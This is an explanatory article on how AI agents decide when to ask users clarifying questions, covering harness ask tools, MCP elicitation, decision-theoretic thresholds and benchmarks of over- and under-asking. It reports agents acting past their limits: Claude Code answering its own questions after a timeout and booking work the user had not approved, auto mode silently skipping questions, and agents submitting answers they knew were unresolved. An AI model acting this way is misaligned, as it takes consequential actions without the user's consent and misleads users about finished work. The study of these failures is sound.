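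A blocking question wastes time if the agent has other work to do. The flight agent could look up Friday's departures while the user decides which trip to move. Vaughan's (2026) blog post about test versions of Codex, *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.3 & alpha.4*, describes a tool for this called `request_user_input_async`. The harness accepts the question and returns at once, so the model keeps working and receives the user's answer in a later turn.

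*Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex displays a count of pending questions, which is less intrusive than a dialog. The user can open, answer or skip each question, and the agent receives no reply to a skipped one. Codex also adds the "Other" choice itself, so developers can't forget it. OpenAI had to correct its instructions to GPT-6 Astra for asking in this way, so that they applied only when the tool was available. Otherwise the model might have treated a question as delivered when nobody would see it.

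With this design, the user and the model share control while a question is open. The user has a decision to make, but the model decides which steps can go ahead without it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the intended behaviour: the model continues with work that doesn't depend on the reply, makes sensible assumptions where appropriate if no reply comes, and waits for the user on consequential decisions. That seems a reasonable policy for the flight agent, which could search but not book while it waits, though it works only if the model recognises that a booking is consequential.

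### When nobody answers

If a tool blocks until the user answers, an agent that asks a question a minute after the user leaves for lunch will wait until they return. In July 2026, Claude Code started to deal with this by answering its own questions and continuing after 60 seconds. In *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), one user reports that the agent picked an option and started work while they were still considering the choice, and that the same thing happened twice more that day.

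Anthropic soon made the timeout optional and off by default. Shihipar, posting later as Thariq on the forum Hacker News, took responsibility and apologised for not making the change optional from the start or listing it in the release notes. Users had complained that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs. Shihipar hadn't intended AskUserQuestion as a safety gate, but had since realised that some people used it as one. One user replied that the original problem was real and that they had lost a lot of work time to a question Claude asked early on.

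In June 2026 a user of Cursor, another programming tool, complained in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that its questions also timed out, and asked for a way to turn this off. Mercer (2026) explains in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* that the time limit in Codex is an optional field in the question itself. Because the model fills in the call, it can set the user's deadline. According to Matins (2026), a news digest, Claude Code's auto mode silently skipped AskUserQuestion until May 2026, even when the user's workflow called for it.

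An ask tool doesn't lock the booking tool while the question is open, and the model can still make any booking after a timeout, so the users who treated the ask tool as a safety gate were relying on protection it doesn't provide. Continuing without an answer is fine when the next step is a search, but for a booking the harness needs a separate check that a timeout can't satisfy.

### Questions from the tool's server

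The airline's own software can provide one such check. In the Model Context Protocol, a server that offers a tool can request information from the user in the middle of a call, which the protocol calls elicitation. The model doesn't have to notice that anything is missing. Suppose it calls `change_booking` and the Friday flight costs 180 dollars more. The server could return this instead of a confirmation:

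```json
{"resultType": "input_required",
 "inputRequests": {"fare": {
   "method": "elicitation/create",
   "params": {
     "mode": "form",
     "message": "Friday's flight costs 180 dollars more. Pay the difference?",
     "requestedSchema": {
       "type": "object",
       "properties": {"pay": {"type": "boolean"}},
       "required": ["pay"]}}}},
 "requestState": "(protected data)"}
```

The client, here the harness, asks the user the question and resends the original call with the answer attached. This arrangement dates from July 2026. Before that, the server sent its question separately while the first call stayed open, as Körbächer (2026) explains in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*. Now the first call ends, and the server doesn't need to store anything between calls because the client returns the `requestState` text unchanged. That text could include the fare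 the airline quoted. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) therefore requires servers to assume an attacker may have altered the text, and to protect it if it affects what they authorise.

The Model Context Protocol distinguishes three responses from the user. "Accept" means that the user submitted the form, "decline" that they explicitly refused, and "cancel" that they closed the dialog without choosing. A server might respond to a refusal by offering a cheaper flight, and to a cancellation by asking again later. Only "accept" carries an answer, so silence can't count as agreement. However, a user who selects "no" in the form above and presses "submit" also sends an "accept", with `pay` set to false, so a server that checked only for "accept" would charge them 180 dollars.

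Forms can contain only simple fields such as text, numbers and fixed choices, and servers must not use them to request passwords or payment details. To collect those, the server sends a web link. The harness must display the full address and get the user's consent before opening it. The user then types the card number into the airline's page, where neither the harness nor the model can read it. In this mode, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the link. The payment may still fail, so when the harness repeats the call, the server has to check whether the user has finished and, if not, ask again.

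Elicitation also depends on the harness. A server may send a question only if the harness has declared that it can handle one. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes a setting that determines whether Codex shows these questions to the user or rejects them automatically. The server has access only to the calls it receives, not to the rest of the conversation, so the airline will probably ask about the 180 dollars even if the user has already told the agent that any fare is fine.

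### Returning the call to the developer

The harness can also pause a call and pass it to the developer's program with all its arguments filled in. In Anthropic's toolkit, the developer writes a function called `canUseTool` that receives these calls as well as Claude's questions. For `change_booking`, the function would receive the booking reference, flight and date that the model had chosen, and the call would not run until the function returned a decision. Like a hook, the function can allow, change or refuse the call. It can wait indefinitely, but if the user may take longer than the program can keep running, a hook can defer the decision so that the program can shut down and later resume from the saved session.

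With this route, the user approves or rejects a specific action that the model has already chosen, whereas an ask tool lets the model request clarification. Approval helps when the model sees nothing to ask about and is about to move the wrong trip, since an ask tool can't catch that mistake. If the developer's program allows edits, a user who sees the mistake can correct the reference without starting again.

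But the user has to be able to see the mistake. A dialog that reads "Allow change_booking for KX4T2P?" means little to someone who hasn't memorized their booking references, so the program should look up the reference and display the route and date. The user won't see a dialog if another of the developer's rules already permits `change_booking`, because the toolkit then runs the tool without calling `canUseTool`.

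## When asking is worth more than acting

An agent with an ask tool still has to choose when to use it. Suppose the account holds one booking, for Thursday, and the only Friday flight with available seats costs 180 dollars more. The agent can pay the difference and book, leave the Thursday booking alone, or ask. Horvitz used expected utility theory to work out a rule for this kind of choice for LookOut, his 1999 email assistant, and recent work on language-model agents relies on the same theory.

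### Two thresholds

The rule starts from a goal $G$ that the user may or may not have. Here, $G$ is wanting the Friday flight at the higher fare. From the evidence $E$, such as the wording of the request and the user's past bookings, the agent estimates the probability $p=p(G\mid E)$. Each option has two utilities between 0 and 1, one for when the user has the goal and one for when they don't. With $A$ for acting, $\neg A$ for doing nothing and $D$ for starting a dialog, the expected utilities are

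$$eu(A)=p\,u(A,G)+(1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$eu(\neg A)=p\,u(\neg A,G)+(1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

$$eu(D)=p\,u(D,G)+(1-p)\,u(D,\neg G)$$

and the agent should choose the option with the highest one. Some plausible numbers for the flight are:

| Option | User wants the flight at this fare | User doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and book | 1 | 0 | $p$ |
| Leave the booking alone | 0.4 | 0.9 | $0.9-0.5p$ |
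| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | $0.7+0.1p$ |

These utilities are invented, but their order follows Horvitz, who expected asking a question to be worth less than doing what the user wants and more than doing something they don't want. Leaving the booking alone is still worth 0.4 to a user who wanted the flight, because they can make the change later.

Asking and doing nothing are equally good when $0.7+0.1p=0.9-0.5p$, or $p=0.33$. Booking and asking are equally good when $p=0.7+0.1p$, or $p=0.78$. The agent should do nothing below 0.33, ask between 0.33 and 0.78, and book above 0.78. Without an ask tool, it should book whenever $p$ is above 0.6, so at $p=0.65$ it would book despite a 35% chance of wasting the user's money.

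Each threshold has the form $a/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the utility lost by choosing the bolder of two options if the user doesn't have the goal, and $b$ is the utility gained if they do. Booking rather than asking risks 0.7 to gain 0.2, so the threshold is $0.7/0.9$. An agent doesn't have to calculate the thresholds while it runs. LookOut came with default utilities, but its users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz pointed out that anyone who sets a threshold directly is implicitly assuming certain utilities.

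### Irreversible bookings and busy users

If the airline allows free cancellation, a wrong booking causes some trouble but no lasting loss, and might be worth 0.5 instead of 0. The expected utility of booking becomes $0.5+0.5p$, and the upper threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.50. The lower threshold stays at 0.33 because it depends only on the utilities of asking and doing nothing. At $p=0.6$, the agent should ask before making a booking it can't cancel but go ahead with one it can, although it is equally unsure in both cases. An instruction such as "ask if you are less than 80% sure" therefore can't suit both bookings.

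But a user can only cancel a mistake they notice. If they notice half the time, a wrong booking is worth about 0.25 and the upper threshold rises again, to 0.69. If the agent's closing message leaves out the fare, the user is less likely to notice a mistake, so a refund policy does less to justify acting without asking.

The cost of disturbing the user is also in the table. If the agent knew what the user wanted, it would get 1 or 0.9, and by asking it gets 0.8 or 0.7, so the question costs 0.2 either way. Changing that cost moves both thresholds:

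| Cost of the question | Ask if the booking is final | Ask if the user can cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $p$ from 0.17 to 0.89 | $p$ from 0.17 to 0.75 |
| 0.2 | $p$ from 0.33 to 0.78 | $p$ from 0.33 to 0.50 |
| 0.3 | $p$ from 0.50 to 0.67 | Never |

With free cancellation and a user who hates interruptions, the agent should never ask, however unsure it is.

Horvitz made the utilities depend on the user's situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is absorbed in other work, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a rush, because the user then loses more if the system does nothing. He also measured how long people read an email before opening their calendar. They took longer over longer messages, up to a limit, so he had LookOut wait accordingly before offering help. When LookOut couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it displayed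 the relevant week instead of guessing. Similarly, the flight agent could hold a seat for a day, if the airline allows it, since a hold is easier to undo than a purchase.

### The value of an answer

If the account holds two bookings, yes or no is no longer enough. A user who doesn't want Thursday's trip moved presumably wants Monday's moved. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general rule from decision theory. The agent has a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability for each thing $\theta$ that the user might want, and $U(\theta,a)$ is the utility of action $a$ if they want $\theta$. Acting now is worth

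$$V(b)=\max_a\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a).$$

Each possible answer $y$ to a question $q$ would change the belief to $b_y$. The value of information is the average improvement:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\sum_y p(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)-V(b).$$

The agent asks the question whose value $\mathrm{VoI}(q)$ exceeds the penalty $c$ for asking by the most, and acts if no question's value exceeds $c$. Say the user asks to move a trip, and means Thursday's with probability 0.7 and Monday's with probability 0.3. Moving the right trip is worth 1 and moving the wrong one is worth 0. Moving Thursday's trip now has an expected value of 0.7, and acting after an answer is worth 1, so the answer is worth 0.3. If the user can undo a wrong move, making it worth 0.5, acting now is worth 0.85. The answer then adds only 0.15, so a question with a penalty of 0.2 isn't worth asking.

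Information that can't change the decision has no value, even if it is important to the user. In an example from *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an agent plans a blend of ingredients for a sweet factory. At the day's true price of glucose syrup, the best possible profit falls from 3,250 to 2,800 dollars, but the best recipe stays the same, so the agent gains nothing by asking about that price. The price of maltose does change the best recipe, so asking about it can be worthwhile.

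In theory, a free answer can't leave an agent worse off on average, because the agent can still do whatever it would have done without the answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this, assuming that the agent updates its belief correctly and then takes the best action available.

Dong and colleagues tested the value-of-information rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, predicting which of three flights a user would choose, and shopping from requests with details removed. They compared it with alternatives including asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They tuned these alternatives for each task and penalty for asking, but the rule matched or beat the best of them in 18 of 20 conditions without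 tuning. The agent also asked more when the stakes were higher. Because a correct diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correct animal, it kept asking about diseases for several rounds after the confidence rule had stopped.

The rule did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. At the highest penalty in the guessing games, Gemini scored −0.96 points, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0. Gemini presumably overestimated how much the answers would help.

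Nguyen-Hien and colleagues account for the user correcting the agent after it acts. Their agent asks only if $V^{\text{ask}}>V^{\text{act}}$, where the value of acting includes what the agent would gain from a correction, minus the user's trouble in making it. On ambiguous factual questions with a small Llama model, the agent needed 5.6 questions to reach its best score of 0.55 when its first answer was final. When a simulated user could correct it, it scored 0.57 with 3.6 questions and corrections combined. The other methods in the comparison didn't cut back in this way. Free cancellation has the same effect in the flight example, where it narrows the range in which asking is best.

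In a second test, the agent planned household tasks for a simulated user with hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. When its prompt included examples of other users, the agent satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences, about six percentage points more than an agent that always asked. Without the examples, it roughly matched the always-asking agent while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

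### Asking the user or looking it up

LookOut could ask only the user, but the flight agent can also search. A search is like a question that has little downside, so the agent should search first whenever the records hold the answer. The difficulty is telling whether the missing information is in the records or known only to the user. An agent asked for a "later" flight can look up every departure and still not know how late the user means.

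Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, estimate this from how the model's choice of next action varies. The model writes $K=5$ interpretations of what the user wants. For each interpretation $k$, it proposes possible next actions and assigns them probabilities $p_k$. The spread of such a distribution is its entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, which is zero when one action is certain. With $\bar p$ as the average of the five distributions, Li and colleagues define

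$$\mathrm{AU}=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k),\qquad \mathrm{EU}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k).$$

AU is high when different interpretations of the request lead to different actions, and only the user can settle which interpretation is right. EU is high when the model is unsure what to do even under a fixed interpretation, which suggests that it lacks facts about the world. If AU is above 0.25, the agent asks the user. Otherwise, it looks things up if EU is above 0.20 and acts if it isn't.

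For example, suppose the user means Thursday's trip in three of the five interpretations and Monday's in the other two, and each interpretation leaves no doubt about the next action. Then EU is 0 and AU is 0.67 (using natural logarithms), so the agent asks. If the user means Thursday's trip in all five, but the model is evenly split between two Friday flights because it hasn't checked which has seats, AU is 0 and EU is 0.69, so the agent searches.

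Unlike Horvitz's rule, these formulas contain no utilities. If one interpretation in five differs from the rest, AU is 0.50 and the agent asks, whether the next action is a harmless search or a final booking. Asking before searching can also produce needless questions. If only one of the two trips had any Friday flights, a search would probably show which trip the user meant, but the agent would already have asked. Li and colleagues have the agent ask first because the right search may depend on the user's goal, which is a fair reason when searches are slow or expensive. I would have the flight agent search first, since its searches take little time or money.

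Li and colleagues tested the method on τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. They first classified 19,022 points in earlier runs at which an agent lacked information or needed to check something. In 89.1% of these cases, the agent could find the answer in records, policies, calculations or the conversation so far, and it needed the user in only 10.9%. They also counted 645 cases in which an agent asked for something it could have retrieved. These figures don't measure how much each step affects the outcome, and an agent can fail a whole task by not asking one question about the user's wishes.

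| Method | Retail success | Airline success | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added questions or checks | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Questions to the user only | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Lookups only | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| Choice between the two | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 21.3 |

The strongest earlier method averaged 23.6%. For the airline, lookups alone did about as well as the full method, and the difference was well within chance for 50 tasks. The evidence for choosing between sources therefore comes mostly from the shop. The scores are low because these agents ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model. With the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, average success rose from 37.1% to 48.2%.

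The method takes a lot of computation, about 30 model calls per decision, and its thresholds don't carry over well between models. When Li and colleagues switched to GLM-4-32B, setting new thresholds raised the success rate from 33.3% to 37.0%.

Looking things up can also make an agent overconfident. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that this happens systematically with tools that gather evidence from noisy sources, such as web search. The airline's own records should cause less overconfidence than a travel blog's account of its fare rules.

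### Choosing the question

Once the agent has decided to ask, it needs a good question. One approach is to choose the question that is expected to reduce uncertainty the most. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, define the expected information gain of a question $q$ as

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=\mathbb{E}_y\big[H(g\mid x)-H(g\mid x,q,y)\big],$$

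where $g$ is the user's goal, $x$ the conversation so far and $y$ the answer. Suppose the user might want either of two trips moved, to either a morning or an evening flight, and all four combinations are equally likely. That is 2 bits of uncertainty. "Which trip?" removes 1 bit. "Is it Thursday's trip, in the morning?" removes 0.81 bits on average, because the likeliest answer is no, which leaves three possibilities.

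An agent can't calculate this exactly for open-ended goals and answers. Deng and colleagues instead score a question after the answer arrives, by how much more probable the true goal $g^*$ has become to the model:

$$R=\frac{1}{L}\big[\log P(g^*\mid x,q,y)-\log P(g^*\mid x)\big].$$

Dividing by $L$, the length of the goal in tokens, keeps long goals from dominating. Computing the score requires a benchmark in which the true goal is known, so Deng and colleagues used the score to train a small model that writes the questions. During training, the simulated user revealed details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. Otherwise the model could have scored well by asking something like "anything else I should know?" every time.

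On τ-bench, averaged over five agent models, success rose from 23.6% to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. As more questions were allowed, success rose at first, then levelled off or fell. The proof that free information never hurts doesn't cover this case, because a real agent doesn't meet its assumptions. Deng and colleagues suggest that the extra conversation distracts the agent.

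There was also little that asking questions could fix. When Deng and colleagues gave an agent running on Qwen3-8B the user's full wishes at the start, it succeeded on 18% of tasks, compared with 15.4% for the vague requests, so most of its failures had causes other than missing information about what the user wanted.

A more basic flaw of information gain is that it counts all information about the user equally. The answer to "Window or aisle?" might remove a full bit of uncertainty about what the user wants, but it is useless if the booking tool can't choose seats. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared information gain with value of information on their ambiguous questions, using the same small Llama model. The agent that maximised information gain asked up to nine questions per conversation and never reached a score of 0.54, while the one that used value of information reached 0.55 with 5.6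 questions. The scores are close, so the main difference is in how many questions the user has to answer.

### Where the numbers come from

All these rules need probabilities, and the value-of-information rules also need utilities. LookOut's text classifier had only one kind of goal to recognise, but a general agent meets requests of every kind. Dong and colleagues asked the model to give a probability for each possibility, and found the results fairly accurate for animals but less so for diseases. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had the model list five things the user might mean, score each from 0 to 10 for how well it fit the conversation, and rescale the scores to add up to 1. Any possibility missing from the list has probability zero, so if the list leaves out a connecting flight, the agent will assign no value to asking about one.

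The utilities in these experiments come from the researchers or the benchmarks. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, although the tenth surely annoys a user more than the first. They describe the fixed penalty as a first approximation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize messages only for the words beyond a limit.

Converting the flight example to dollars helps check its numbers. In the first table, a question lowers the score by 0.2, and an unwanted booking lowers it by 0.9 compared with leaving the ticket alone. If the unwanted booking loses 180 dollars, the question is equivalent to losing 40 dollars, which seems far too much for a few seconds of the user's time. If the question is valued at 2 dollars instead, the agent should ask unless it is about 99% sure the user wants the booking. The threshold of 0.78 illustrates the rule but would be reckless for real purchases.

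### Whether stated confidence can serve as p

A threshold of 99% is useful only if the model's probabilities are close to its actual success rates. The easiest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one, but the answer can be much too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on only 22% of tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) found that GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, was overconfident on all five benchmarks tested. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points.

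An agent may expect to fail because the task is hard or because the request is unclear, and a question to the user helps only in the second case, so even an accurate forecast of success wouldn't be $p$. Matsnev therefore has the model report both its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request, and makes it ask when the uncertainty reaches 0.5. He removed details from half the requests in two benchmarks and measured F1, which is high only if an agent asks about most of the incomplete requests and few of the complete ones. On household tasks, average F1 across five models was 73% higher than with a single confidence score.

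But the second number isn't comparable across models. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks, F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.07 for GPT-5.1 and rose from 0.72 to 0.88 for DeepSeek-v3.2. A developer would have to find the right threshold for each model, as Li and colleagues did for theirs.

Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, started with a 7-billion-parameter model whose confidence predicted success hardly better than chance. Training it on the outcomes of its own attempts cut its calibration error on household tasks from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. That would help the flight agent notice that a rebooking was difficult, but not necessarily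 that it was about to move the wrong trip. If the booking tool can't undo its changes, having the harness require approval seems wiser than relying on the model's confidence.

### Questions that pay off only together

The rules so far are for valuing one question at a time, assuming that the agent acts after the answer. This can make useful questions look worthless. Suppose there is an afternoon flight at no extra cost and a morning flight for 180 dollars more. The morning flight is worth 1 if the user has a meeting at noon and their employer will pay, and 0 otherwise. The afternoon flight is worth 0.6 in any case. The two conditions are independent, and each holds with probability 0.5.

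Without asking, the agent should book the afternoon flight. If it asks about the meeting and hears "yes", the morning flight is worth 0.5 on average, still less than 0.6. The answer can't change the decision, so the question has no value on its own, and neither does the question about the employer. Asking both raises the expected utility to $0.25\times1+0.75\times0.6=0.70$, a gain of 0.10. A one-step rule misses this gain, even if each question lowers utility by only 0.01.

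Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in more realistic planning tasks. They measure the value of a hidden fact $h$, given a set $S$ of other hidden facts that the agent already knows, as

$$\Delta_h(S)=\min_x\max\{\ell(x;\theta_S),\ \ell(x;\theta_{S\cup\{h\}})\}.$$

Here $\theta_S$ is the planning problem with only the facts in $S$ added to the records, and $\ell$ is the loss from plan $x$, from 0 for the best plan to 1 for one that is impossible to carry out. The formula gives the loss that even the safest plan risks if the agent doesn't know whether $h$ holds. Computing it requires no probabilities, but it requires a solver and a complete model of the problem, which an agent rarely has in the middle of a conversation.

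In a task about scheduling shared rides, learning that each ride had a 25-minute limit was worth 0 to an agent that had only the records, but 0.141 to one that knew all the other hidden facts. Learning one vehicle's early return time was worth 0.353 to the first agent and 0.007 to the second. An agent that chose its questions by looking one step ahead from the records would ask about the vehicle but not about the limit.

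The four language models that Tang and colleagues tested were not much better at telling such facts apart. They uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32 to 41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't.

Looking further ahead would help, but the number of possible conversations grows quickly with each step. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their one-step estimate is short-sighted and leave longer ones to future work. They also had their household agent ask all its questions before it started, which avoids the possibility that an answer loses value once the work is under way. Valuing several questions as a group would partly correct the short-sightedness. An agent could ask about the meeting and the employer on the same form, as Claude Code's ask tool allows, and compare the gain of 0.10 with the penalty for one interruption.

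## Whether current models ask at the right moments

To test whether an agent asks when it should, researchers need tasks in which they know what information is missing. Most agent benchmarks give complete instructions and reward only a correct result, so an agent that makes a lucky guess scores as well as one that asks. Several groups have therefore removed information from complete tasks.

### Removing information from a task

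Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, automated the removal. A language model reads the full instructions, marks short pieces of information that could come out, and rates each one 0, 0.5 or 1 on two scales. Criticality measures how badly the task goes wrong if the agent uses the wrong value, and guessability measures how easily the agent could recover the right one. The best candidates for removal have the highest value of

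$$\text{criticality}\times(1-\text{guessability}).$$

In "move my flight to Friday", the word "Friday" would score 1, because a wrong day ruins the task and the agent can't look up the right one. The flight number matters just as much, but the agent can look it up if there is only one booking, so removing it would test very little.

Pu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of missing information:

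| Kind | What the agent doesn't know | A version for the flight agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Sort out my flight" |
| Constraint | Which rules or limits apply | The highest acceptable fare |
| Input | Which data or source to use | Which of two bookings to change |
| Context | Background that the user takes for granted | What "my usual airport" means |

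Pu and colleagues also tried three ways of removing a detail. One task asked for sky-blue header cells and gave the exact colour code. Deletion removed the colour entirely, vague wording replaced it with "a specific shade of blue", and generic wording replaced it with "an appropriate color". In a trial with one model on office tasks, success was lowest with vague wording, at 19%, compared with 28% for generic wording and 30% for deletion. They suggest that a phrase such as "the file" leads agents to make confident assumptions, while a complete gap is easier to notice. Their published tasks use only deletion, so the tasks may be easier in this respect than the requests people type.

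An agent doesn't always need to ask about a detail that has been removed from its task, so Pu and colleagues ran agents on each altered task and sorted the tasks by the results. A task is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed and the results vary, and benign if the agent reliably works out what is missing. They discarded tasks that had become different but complete requests, such as "find all users aged 18 to 34" with the ages removed. This left 285 tasks from three existing benchmarks of tool use, office work and code repair.

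In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), trained annotators inserted the gaps by hand. The benchmark has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, with three to five gaps each. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing information, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguities, such as which countries belong to the Middle East, and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California that names schools in the south.

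The agent can ask about a gap through a tool called `ask_human`. A second language model compares the question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question is about one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question".

An agent discovers many of the gaps only after it has started work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it could just read the task. Similarly, the flight agent can't ask which of two bookings to move until it has searched and found both. An agent that asked questions only at the start would therefore miss some important ones.

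### A score for asking

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also penalise irrelevant questions. Let $B$ be the set of gaps in a task and $Q$ the set of questions the agent asks. $B_{\text{addr}}$ contains the gaps that the agent's questions resolve, and $Q_{\text{rel}}$ contains the questions that target a gap. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|Q_{\text{rel}}|}{|Q|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|B_{\text{addr}}|}{|B|},\qquad \text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

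Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent resolves four of them by asking fifty questions. Its recall is 80%, but only four of the fifty questions were relevant, so its precision is 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, but Ask-F1 is 14.5% because it is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower number. An agent that asks only one question about the same task and resolves one gap has 100% precision but 20% recall, so its Ask-F1 is 33%.

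Like information gain, Ask-F1 does not account for stakes. This matters little in HiL-Bench, where every gap is serious enough to ruin the task.

### How far success falls

Trinh and colleagues compared how four models from early 2026 performed when they received all the missing information at the start and when they had to ask for it. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

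| Model | Databases, told everything | Databases, had to ask | Ask-F1 | Software, told everything | Software, had to ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

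On database tasks, success fell from 86–91% to 5–39%. Trinh and colleagues designed the tasks to require asking the user, and rejected any that their reference models could solve more than 5% of the time without the ask tool, so the results don't estimate how often agents fail in everyday use. In ordinary work, agents can usually look up what they lack, as in the customer-service runs that Li and colleagues classified.

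The tasks are also all-or-nothing. If an agent had an independent 80% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in only 41% of attempts. An agent can therefore do fairly well on single questions and still have a poor success rate.

LHAW mixes tasks that need a question with tasks that don't, and its results are less extreme. Averaged over the models, success on tool-use tasks fell from 96% to 44% when information was missing and rose to 73% when the agents could ask. For code repair, the figures were 91%, 73% and 79%. For office work, they were 66%, 30% and 37%, so being able to ask recovered only a small part of the loss.

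The ask tool helped mainly where it should, on the outcome-critical tasks. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 14% to 70% on the outcome-critical tool-use tasks. On the benign ones, GPT-5.2 scored 85% with the tool and 95% without it, a difference of only two tasks in twenty.

### Who asks too much and who too little

The same five models behaved very differently in LHAW. This table gives the share of attempts in which each model asked at least one question:

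| Model | Tool use | Office work | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Asking the user questions raised the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tool-use tasks by 32 percentage points each, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions as Claude. Among attempts that included questions, a language model acting as reviewer judged that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of its attempts and Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31% of its attempts.

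The same habit helped in code repair, where GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and gained nothing. How often a model asks therefore doesn't show by itself whether it asks too much.

HiL-Bench makes under-asking and over-asking easier to separate. GPT-5.3-Codex under-asked on database tasks, averaging one question per task when each task contained about four gaps. More than half of its questions were relevant, but it resolved only 14% of the gaps. In another case of under-asking, GPT-5.4 had to find places with "stable economic conditions". The documentation stated that the database had no column for economic resilience, but GPT-5.4 wrote a query using that column anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned towards over-asking on the database tasks, with 6.6 questions each. It resolved 59% of the gaps, but only 36% of its questions were relevant.

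Claude Opus 4.6 had the best balance on databases. It resolved 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant. In software tasks it asked just as often, but only 26% of its questions were relevant. It also sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues conclude that Claude can detect uncertainty without acting on it, but the evidence is thin. When the ask tool was available, they found this pattern in 40% of a group of only 20 failures.

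HiL-Bench describes such profiles as stable traits of each model family. A comparison with LHAW casts doubt on this, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked the most questions in LHAW, and the company's next models asked the fewest in HiL-Bench. The two studies used different tasks and different models, so it is hard to say which caused the change. Either way, a developer can't assume that a company's next model will ask as often as its last.

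The harness makes a large difference too. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial programming agents. With the agents' standard settings, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. Both have built-in ask tools but hardly used them, and some of the harnesses discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had finished planning. After Trinh and colleagues added a second ask tool and detailed instructions about asking, Codex solved 53% and Claude Code solved 15%.

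The two agents responded to different instructions. Codex went from 0.5 to 4.7 questions per attempt when it was told that it must ask or it would fail. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from existing code. That rule suits HiL-Bench, where the code never contains the answer, but in ordinary work it would cause many needless questions.

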